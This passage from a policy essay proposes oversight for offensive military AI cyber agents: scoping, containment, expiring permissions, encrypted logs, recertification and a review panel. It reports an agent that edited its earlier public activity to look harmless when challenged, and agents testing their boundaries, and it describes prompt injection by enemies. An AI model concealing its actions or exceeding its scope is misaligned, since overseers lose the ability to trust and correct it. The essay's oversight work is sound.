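A reviewer could confine the loitering munition to an empty patch of desert, but few parts of cyberspace are similarly free of civilian systems. The depot's scheduling software might run on rented servers that also hold a clinic's records, and a list of approved network addresses would not show that the servers are shared.

The approval should name the target system, describe how to recognise it, and state which changes the agent may make and for how long. Before the operation, intelligence staff should find out who else depends on the same equipment. The agent should have to confirm that it has reached the right system before it changes anything, and ask a person if it cannot. If, for example, a targeted depot shares equipment with a clinic and nobody can separate their software, the reviewer could restrict the agent to reading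 files or leave the operation to human specialists. The commander would still have to judge whether any expected harm to the clinic was excessive.

Written instructions help contain an agent, but they are not enough. AISI had not told its agents to stay away from real people, because such warnings had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It now wants containment that works even if a model tests its boundaries. An army can contain an agent most easily by running it on the army's own servers and passing every command through separate software that rejects anything outside the approved scope. Commands from a copy running inside the enemy's network do not pass through that software, so the reviewer should ask why the operation needs such a copy, and approve fewer permissions if it does.

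The enemy may also try to take over the agent by leaving text for it to read. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that a language model processes instructions and data in a single stream, so it cannot reliably tell an order from a document. They recommend an industry guideline called the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of these three at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions. An offensive agent can hardly avoid untrusted content and consequential actions, so the army should keep its secrets, including the details of other operations, out of the agent's reach.

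### Lost contact and human approval

An operator cannot abort an agent that has lost contact, just as an operator cannot abort a jammed munition. The agent may also stay silent on purpose, because messages to its operator could reveal the operation. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed", and the army can do neither while the agent is silent.

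Permission that expires is more reliable than a stop command, which may never arrive. The depot agent could receive permission for 15 minutes at a time and stop if nobody renews it. A longer period would make the operation harder to detect but would also give an error more time to spread, so the reviewer should set a maximum before the planners choose the period.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. If it has changed half of a database when its permission runs out, leaving the database that way might damage records that civilians also use. The agent must be able to reach a safe final state, such as by restoring the original data, and testers should cut contact with it at many moments to check that it does so. If it cannot restore the data, a person should approve the change before it begins.

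However, as Dotterrer and colleagues point out, checking every action removes the benefit of autonomy, while checking too rarely lets errors build up unseen. If each check takes two minutes, approving all 200 actions would take six hours and 40 minutes. If only eight enter a new network or change something, approving just those would take 16 minutes. The reviewer should make sure those eight include every action that could harm civilians.

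Some researchers doubt that a person must approve such actions. Dotterrer and colleagues cite work suggesting that agents can act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a human in the loop, and may avoid errors that people make under stress. This is plausible when an agent has to recognise a protected system from a clear list, but less convincing when it has to decide whether harm to a clinic is excessive, because that depends on the military value of the depot that day.

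### Logs that an enemy might read

AISI could reconstruct what its agents had done because it had records of all 122 runs, which staff searched with software and then by hand. A military investigator would also need records of the release number, the instructions, every command and result, any program the agent wrote, and each human approval. Software outside the model should record the commands, because an agent's own explanation of its actions may be incomplete or wrong. One of AISI's agents edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

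When the agent runs on the army's servers, the complete log can stay there. A log inside the enemy's network is much riskier, because it could reveal the target, the army's methods and what else the army knows. The army can encrypt each entry with a key that can't decrypt it, and keep the decryption key at home. Someone who captured the log then couldn't read the old entries or make the agent decrypt them. The agent should also send entries home whenever contact allows, then delete the local copies.

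Even so, the army may lose the record of an agent that fails while out of contact, which is the case investigators most need to understand. The reviewer cannot remove this conflict between secrecy and accountability. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent that cannot send its records home keep reading data but make no further changes.

### Who approves an agent, and when approval ends

Directive 3000.09 excluded cyber tools in 2023, so it does not require senior review of a US cyber agent. The governance board at Army Cyber Command does part of what that review would do by deciding which tasks an agent may do alone. The board can see the agents' daily work, which three officials at the Pentagon could not, but its members belong to the command that wants to use the agents. In August, Eubank said his command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according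 to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

Eubank has also said that the command writes guardrails from human experience and then reduces them step by step as agents learn. Treating agents like trainees is sensible up to a point, but an agent's model can be replaced, and the new model may not be as trustworthy as the old one. Each reduction in the guardrails should count as a change to the agent's permissions and have its own test results. A new model should start again under the stricter limits.

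Recertification is especially important when the model improves. A more accurate recogniser usually makes a munition safer, but a more capable agent may find routes that its limits were not designed to block. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

Fixed dates still help, but a year would be too long for an agent whose supplier releases several models in that time. Ninety days would be a reasonable starting point, and a change to any of the four parts should end the approval sooner. Goussac and Liivoja's Lieber Institute article describes buying some military AI as more like buying a service than buying goods. The comparison fits an agent well because the army is approving a supply of changing versions and has to keep checking new ones as they arrive.

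### Proposal: a review file for the depot agent

The following file is a proposal for the hypothetical agent, not a description of any state's practice. Its numbers are starting points for discussion.

| Item | Proposed entry |
|---|---|
| Release | One number covering the model, instructions, tools and permissions, with a fingerprint of each |
| Purpose | Disable the ammunition scheduling software at one named depot for up to 72 hours, in a way the army can reverse |
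| Scope | Three named systems, with no changes to any system that civilians use |
| New tools | Programs that read data are allowed. Programs that copy themselves, erase data or act as booby traps are banned. A person approves anything else |
| Test evidence | 149 complete runs without leaving the scope, on a range with imitation civilian systems, plus a separate series of tasks with no lawful solution |
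| Human decisions | Approval before the agent enters a new network or changes anything |
| Lost contact | Permission ends after 15 minutes, and the agent restores what it has changed |
| Records | Complete log on the army's servers, and encrypted entries anywhere else |
| Known gaps | The range does not reproduce the depot's oldest equipment |
| Responsible people | The named lawyer, the independent tester and the official who accepts the remaining risk |
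| Expiry | 90 days, or earlier if a trigger occurs |

The entry on known gaps may be the most useful to the official who approves an operation. If new intelligence shows that the depot relies mainly on its oldest equipment, the official can see at once that the tests do not cover that equipment.

These events should end or suspend the approval:

- **A new model.** Testers repeat all the runs, even if the supplier calls the update minor.
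- **New instructions or tools.** Testers repeat the runs that the change could affect, and a lawyer checks whether the expected effects are still the same.
- **Wider permissions.** The lawyer decides again, because the agent can now do something that nobody has reviewed.
- **A change at the target.** If the depot moves its software to servers that civilians share, the operation waits for a new assessment.
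- **Any action outside the scope.** The army suspends every copy of that release, even if the action did no harm.
- **An incident elsewhere.** If another user reports unsanctioned behaviour by the same model, testers check whether the depot agent's limits would have stopped it.

The last trigger depends on organisations sharing what went wrong. AISI published its findings and named the models, so any reviewer whose agent uses one of them can act on the report. A secret programme would learn from such reports without having to disclose its own failures.

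Preparing the file would take time and money, and a small armed force might struggle to run 149 realistic tests after every model update. The force could reduce the burden by updating less often or by limiting the agent to reading data. A read-only agent still poses legal and political risks, but reviewers would need much less evidence about physical damage and lost services.

### Extending the directive or creating a cleared panel

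Dotterrer and colleagues want the US government to define the objectives, limits and applicable law for AI in operational use. The two obvious ways to build a check on offensive agents into such a framework are to extend Directive 3000.09 to cyber or to create a panel of reviewers with access to secret programmes.

The Department of Defense directive excludes offensive cyber agents in a single line. Removing that line would subject them to the directive's requirements for realistic testing and human judgment. But many would still escape senior review, because the directive exempts from it weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. An agent that disables scheduling software arguably qualifies for this exemption. Lawyers could also argue for leaving agents out by citing the Air Force's view that cyber capabilities are not weapons.

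Deleting the line could also make the directive cover too much. Automated tools that defend the Pentagon's networks might need extra paperwork, although they have to react within seconds. The directive would work better with a separate category for agents that can alter or disable another party's systems without a person approving each change. Within that category, only agents whose failure could cause physical damage or disrupt essential civilian services would need approval from senior officials.

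A panel with security clearances could handle the rest. It might have five members, including a lawyer, a tester, a machine-learning specialist and an experienced cyber operator, none of them answerable to the command that wants the agent. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the June memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with external regulators. A panel inside the Pentagon would be consistent with that, unlike an outside body with a veto. Outsiders could still advise. AISI, for example, plans to have its own incident reviewed independently by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

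The most common objection is that review would take too long. The White House wants the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". Breaking Defense quotes a remark, made at an Army exercise on AI-driven cyberattacks, that wartime might bring "a different risk appetite". That argument is strong for defenders, who cannot choose when an attack comes. Offensive operations often allow more preparation, and the panel would review each release once, before anyone needed it, rather than every operation. For urgent changes, the panel could let the command approve a small update for a few days while the panel checked the test results.

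The secrecy objection is harder to answer. A flaw in an enemy's software may become useless once the enemy learns of it, so each additional person who knows about it adds risk. But a panel member needs to know what the agent may do and how often it left its scope, and usually does not need to know the particular flaw. Where the flaw matters, one member could examine it and report to the others. Some risk would remain, and commands will probably use it to argue for exempting their most sensitive agents, which may also be the most dangerous.

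Pentagon officials could also reply that they already approve individual operations. But they may not know how the agent behaves when it cannot complete its task, and may have no time to find out. The panel should therefore give them the review file and leave the choice of target to them. If the panel refuses to clear a release, the operation should stop unless a named senior official overrules the panel in writing.
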